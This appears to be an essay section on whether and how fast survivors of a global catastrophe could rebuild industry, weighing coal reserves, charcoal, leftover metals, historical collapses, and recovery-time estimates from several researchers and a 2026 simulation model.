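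Sulphuric acid, which is used to make fertiliser, batteries and much else, is harder to make. Miners have taken most of the sulphur from easily reached volcanic deposits. Survivors could roast pyrite, or fool's gold, and turn the gas into acid, but they would need someone who understands the chemistry well.

Water wheels and windmills need little more than carpentry and some iron. Steam engines are harder to build. In an early engine, steam fills a cylinder and condenses, the pressure inside drops, and the outside air pushes the piston down. If the piston fits badly, air leaks in and the engine loses power.

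Generating electricity takes copper wire, magnets and something to turn them. During the Bosnian War, civilians made floating generators out of car alternators. Researchers who fitted a traditional windmill with a generator got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year from it, an average of about 6 kilowatts. A village could run lights, a radio and a small workshop on that. But the average European uses about 40,000 kilowatt-hours of energy a year, counting fuel as well as electricity, so the windmill would supply roughly one person at that rate.

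Nobody knows how many people a complete industrial economy needs. Some of the closest estimates come from studies of Mars settlements. In 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), the writer Zach Weinersmith says the lowest figure he found for an economically independent settlement was 100,000 people, which assumed big advances in AI and robotics. He thinks a settlement would need about a million people, perhaps far more, to survive losing contact with Earth. Survivors on Earth might manage with fewer because they would have air, soil and scrap, but they couldn't count on having the advanced robots assumed in the lowest estimate.

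### Which steps survivors could skip

Inventors in the past had to discover what was possible as well as how to do it. In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, Dartnell picked germ theory as the most useful thing to tell somebody 2,000 years ago. With a recipe for glass, that person could have built a microscope and seen the germs. Dartnell made glass himself in a weekend from sand, seashells and soda ash, and he thinks the Romans could have made a microscope if they had known what to do.

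He also imagines a medieval-looking windmill with a generator inside. Millers had windmills for centuries before anyone understood electromagnetism, but people who already knew the principle could go straight from building windmills to generating electricity with them.

Survivors could use old solar panels until they wore out, but only an advanced industry can make new ones, because they need silicon about as pure as the silicon in computer chips. After that, survivors could still make mirrors, which take only easy chemistry, and use them to focus sunlight and boil water for a steam engine.

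Instructions help only if they suit the reader's tools. While writing the book, Dartnell downloaded about ten gigabytes of material on simple technology, much of it intended for poor countries. He found 80% of it useless and about 5% extremely valuable.

Dartnell wants someone to write a much fuller manual, with different starting points depending on how much survivors had lost. A realistic test would take thousands of people and perhaps generations, so nobody has tried the whole sequence.

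### Whether enough coal is left

The first coal was easy to mine. *Building the World* describes people digging it from shallow pits and lifting it out in baskets. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine later allowed much deeper mines. Early engines wasted most of their fuel, but that mattered little at a coal mine, where fuel was plentiful.

In *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?* (2015), Dartnell considers what would happen without that cheap fuel. In a passage reprinted in *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016), he doubts that people could have tested such wasteful engines without easily mined coal, or built internal combustion engines without first learning from steam. This is a strong objection for people starting from nothing, but survivors with a working engine to copy, or even a rusty one and a manual, could skip much of the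 learning and many of the wasteful prototypes.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that humanity would probably industrialise again even if 99% of people died, because the survivors would still have machines, buildings and libraries. But he makes an exception for a world that has used up its fossil fuels, which is partly why he wants people to stop burning them soon.

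MacAskill and Dartnell disagree less than this suggests. Dartnell told 80,000 Hours that his essay deliberately imagined a future, or a region, without accessible coal. He thinks most of the easy oil is gone but plenty of coal remains close enough to the surface for open-cast mining. China and Russia, for instance, have a lot of it.

Rodriguez supports the same view with the example of the North Antelope Rochelle mine in the United States, which produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice what Britain produced in 1850. It's a surface mine, so survivors could reach the coal without especially advanced technology.

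The comparison is incomplete because a mine's yearly output doesn't measure how much coal is left. *Should we buy coal mines?* gives a lower output for North Antelope, 66 million tons. Even at that output, the mine digs up in a year as much coal as would have lasted Britain about 16 months at its 1850 rate of use. Surface mines also use enormous machines to clear away the rock above the coal, so survivors with picks and carts would do best at an abandoned pit where the coal was already exposed, provided it hadn't flooded.

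National estimates of coal reserves have proved unreliable. Mining Monthly reports that Britain's first survey, in the nineteenth century, found enough coal for 900 years, while a later estimate was only 12 years. The estimate for the United States fell from 5,000 years to 400 by 1974. Such figures depend on prices and on how fast people burn coal, so they are a poor guide to what a much smaller population could dig.

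Estimates for all recoverable fossil fuels range from 1 to 3 trillion tonnes of carbon. If survivors could reach 1% of the lower figure, they would have 10 billion tonnes, or about 200 years of British coal output at the 1850 rate. But these estimates include oil and gas, and they don't separate coal near the surface from coal a kilometre down. Enough easily mined coal probably exists today for another industrial revolution somewhere, though perhaps not where the survivors are. Australia, which did best in Boyd and Wilson's ranking of islands, is also one of the world's largest coal exporters.

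The supply of easily mined coal will shrink, because companies dig the cheapest coal first and the global move away from fossil fuels has stalled (Oxford Net Zero, 2026). A collapse in 2150 might leave survivors much less of it than a collapse in 2030. Rodriguez thinks humanity might have the resources to recover once or a few times, but is much less sure that it could do so many times.

### Heat without coal

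Wind and water could supply electricity without coal. Producing the heat to make steel, bricks and cement would be harder. Mirrors can concentrate sunlight, but they can't easily reach the temperatures inside a blast furnace, according to *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?*, which quotes Dartnell's essay. People would have to burn something to get most industrial heat.

Charcoal is the obvious fuel. Dartnell points out that Brazil already uses it to make a large share of its steel. If a catastrophe killed most people, farmland would turn back into forest within a decade or two, so survivors would have plenty of wood for making charcoal.

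Survivors could run short of wood for fuel again as their numbers grew. If a hectare of managed woodland yields one tonne of charcoal a year, replacing the 50 million tons of coal that Britain produced in 1850 would take about 50 million hectares, more than twice the area of Great Britain. Wood prices were already rising near English towns in the Elizabethan age, which encouraged people to turn to coal. A world of 80 million people would have enough land, but charcoal is bulky and crumbles when transported, so ironworks would have to stay close to forests.

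Hydropower could do some of the heating, because an electric arc can melt scrap steel. Survivors near a working dam could in principle run a small steel industry without coal, as long as they could keep the dam and furnace in repair. Without coal, industry would probably return more slowly and on a smaller scale, but I see no step that makes its return impossible.

### Metals already out of the ground

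Miners have used up many of the richest ores, but most of the metal is still around. The world makes more than 1.5 billion tonnes of steel a year, enough to give each of 80 million survivors nearly 19 tonnes. Dartnell says even badly corroded metal is in effect a rich ore, so people could smelt the remains of a skyscraper a thousand years later with the methods of the 1600s.

Some materials would be harder to recover. Concrete survives as lumps of rock that are difficult to reuse. Much of the phosphorus in fertiliser washes away, although Rodriguez thinks mineral deposits will last for centuries. Electronics contain many metals in amounts too small for a village smith to separate.

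Rodriguez guesses that leftover goods and depleted resources together would multiply the speed of recovery by between 0.5 and 1.5, so they might slow it down or speed it up.

### What past recoveries can tell us

The Black Death reached Europe in 1347 and killed between a quarter and a half of its people. The population took about two centuries to recover, but farms, towns and workshops kept going. Each survivor had more land and tools, and some historians think this eventually helped Britain industrialise. But Rodriguez cites the economist Gregory Clark, who found that the economic gains had disappeared within a century.

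Recovery took longer after the Late Bronze Age collapse. Between about 1200 and 1150 BC, Mycenaean Greece and the Hittite Empire fell, while Egypt and Assyria grew much weaker. Greeks stopped writing for roughly four centuries, then adapted the Phoenician alphabet.

The city of Rome once had more than a million people. Its population plunged in the fifth century AD, the last western emperor fell in 476, and the city didn't regain its old size until the 1930s. According to Rodriguez, builders also mostly lost the ability to make concrete structures and didn't regain it until 1824. The Pantheon was still standing as an excellent example, but they had no adequate instructions.

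Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk, warns against imagining such collapses as sudden disasters. His book *Goliath's Curse*, quoted in Grist, suggests that a peasant in Spain may hardly have noticed the fall of Rome. But peasants grew their own food, so the example is much less reassuring for people who buy theirs. Kemp also argues that civilizations are hierarchies in which powerful people take more and more, and that the resulting inequality helps cause collapse. If so, survivors who rebuilt the same kind of state might be setting up another collapse.

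Haydn Belfield, in a chapter of *How Worlds Collapse*, considers a permanent collapse unlikely but doesn't rule it out. He thinks the more important question is which political and moral systems would dominate a recovered world, since they could be worse than today's. For example, a warlord who controlled the only working steelworks might speed up the return of industry and rule everyone who needed steel.

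All of these recoveries had help from outside. The Greeks had Phoenician traders, and the eastern half of the Roman Empire outlived the western half by nearly a thousand years. The atomic bomb killed about 140,000 people in Hiroshima in 1945, and the city regained its population within a decade with help from the rest of Japan.

China's industrialisation gives some idea of how much a country gains from others that industrialised before it. Jehn reports that the share of Chinese workers in farming fell from about 80% to 25% in 50 years, with the help of those countries' technology. The first industrial countries took about 500 years to make the whole transition. After a global collapse, survivors would have no such help unless industry had survived somewhere, so one working industrial region could save everyone else centuries. Without one, books and machines would make up for part of the loss,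 but survivors would have nobody to send engineers or sell them spare parts.

### How long recovery might take

Jehn divides the path from foraging to industry into three stages and estimates the usual length of each:

| Stage | Typical time | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging to settled farming or herding | 2,000 years, perhaps 500 after a partial setback | Early farming in the Near East; prehistoric population declines |
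| Early farming to a pre-industrial state | 2,500 years | Growth of social complexity in 23 regional histories |
| Pre-industrial state to modern industry | 500 years | Fall in the share of farm workers since about 1500 |

The steps take about 5,000 years in total, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500, assuming a stable climate and other favourable conditions. Jehn thinks survivors would probably return to pre-industrial society but is unsure whether they would industrialise again. A reader objected that the last row leaves out energy, since people could leave farming only because fossil fuels replaced so much of their labour. If so, 500 years is too short for survivors without coal.

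Many survivors would also start further along than Jehn's starting point. Smallholders already farm, and many live in states with schools and workshops. Unless they lost all of that, they would have to repeat only part of the path.

Rodriguez instead starts with how often an industrial revolution might happen if history ran again. Some economic historians think ancient Rome or Song China came close. Between 960 and 1127, the Song had blast furnaces, printing and water-powered textile machines. Other historians think Britain needed a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention.

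Rodriguez treats industrialisation as equally likely in any year after farming begins. If the average wait is *m* years, the chance that it has happened within *t* years is

1 − e^(−*t*/*m*).

With an average wait of 10,000 years, there is a 90% chance that it takes between 500 and 30,000. A more pessimistic average is 90,000 years. Rodriguez then guesses how much faster or slower survivors would be:

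| Influence | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Leftover goods and depleted resources | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Books and surviving examples | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Distrust of technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

The low figures multiply to 2.7 and the high ones to 90. Dividing 10,000 years by these products gives Rodriguez's best guess of 100 to 3,700 years. The pessimistic guess is 1,000 to 33,000 years.

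Institutions and values account for most of the estimated speed of recovery, but Rodriguez calls their influence very speculative. Without it, the best guess becomes about 1,100 to 18,000 years. The estimate therefore depends more on whether survivors keep habits such as scientific testing and respect for property than on coal or books.

Rodriguez also puts the chance that humanity eventually regains advanced technology at between 97% and 99.99%. This relies on the low estimate of natural extinction risk that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, and assumes that nothing else could prevent recovery, such as a second human-made catastrophe or people surviving indefinitely without industry. A commenter on the draft expected a much faster recovery, with twentieth-century technology within ten years in most cases. That seems possible only where power stations, factories and their staff largely survive.

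### The 2026 collapse-and-recovery model

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* simulates ten possible futures over 1,000 years, running each one 200 times with slightly different numbers. In every active year, a civilization's technology grows and its resources shrink, each by a fixed amount. The civilization collapses if its resources run out or a random disaster strikes. It then keeps a fraction of its technology, stays inactive for a recovery period, and restarts with a fraction of its original resources.

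That last quantity is the recovery fraction. Leaving out random disasters, each restart lasts

*A* = recovery fraction × original resources ÷ yearly use,

and the share of time the civilization is active after its first collapse is *A*/(*A* + recovery delay).

In a scenario called Restoration, a society rebuilding after an earlier collapse begins with 400 units of resources and uses 1.5 a year, so it lasts about 267 years. It then waits 60 years and restarts with 20% of the original stock, or 80 units, which last 53 years. The cycle repeats, and after the first collapse the society is active about 47% of the time. Either doubling the recovery fraction or halving the delay would raise this to 64%. The simulated average is 57% when random disasters and the long first period are included.

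Across the ten scenarios, civilizations are active between 38% and 100% of the time. The recovery fraction and the rate of resource use usually have the largest effects. Near certain thresholds, a small change in either can make a large difference, which the paper gives as a reason to invest in preparations such as seed vaults.

These numbers can't tell anyone how likely recovery is. Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, who built the model, state that they chose the values for collapse and recovery to fit each story rather than from observation. Several results follow directly from those choices:

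- Recovery always happens, because the equations restore resources after every delay.
- It happens quickly, because the delays in scenarios that collapse are only 20 to 100 years. Rodriguez's most optimistic figure is about 100.
- The amount of technology that survives hardly matters, because a society counts as active whenever it has resources, even if it has lost most of its technology.
- Two scenarios never collapse, because they use up no resources and face no random disasters.

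Living with the Land, supposedly a low-impact society, has the least activity of the ten scenarios, at 38%, because it has the fastest resource use and the longest delay. This is weak evidence about whether real subsistence farmers would do badly. The model is more useful for showing that saving more resources can make up for restarting later, and vice versa.

### How far each kind of survivor might get

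The table gives judgements, not forecasts. It assumes that the climate stays close to normal and that no AI interferes with rebuilding. A generation is about 30 years, and "industry" means factories, engines and electricity, but not necessarily computer chips.

| Survivors | After a generation | After a century | After a millennium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated foragers and gardeners | Much as before, with some scavenged steel | More villages, perhaps more farming | Possibly states; industry unlikely without outside contact |
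| Millions of smallholders with markets and schools | Farming, smithing and repaired machines | Towns, charcoal iron and local electricity | Industry more likely than not |
| One sheltered group of about 100 | Basic farming if they learn in time, with leftover tools | Probably gone or part of a larger community | No separate future likely |
| Millions from shelters like Switzerland's | Hydropower, workshops and some factories | Industry at an early twentieth-century level, if trade resumes | Full industry likely |
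| 800,000 scattered survivors | Small farming communities with radios and scrap metal | Farming towns in the best places; many skills lost | States likely; industry about an even chance |
| Tens of millions of scattered survivors | Farming, with working industry in a few regions | Several industrial regions, or none if the first ones fail | Industry likely |

For most scattered survivors, technology would probably decline before it improved. Someone aged 30 at the time of the catastrophe might still be repairing generators at 60, using parts from abandoned buildings. Their grandchildren would find fewer parts and might have to wind new coils themselves.
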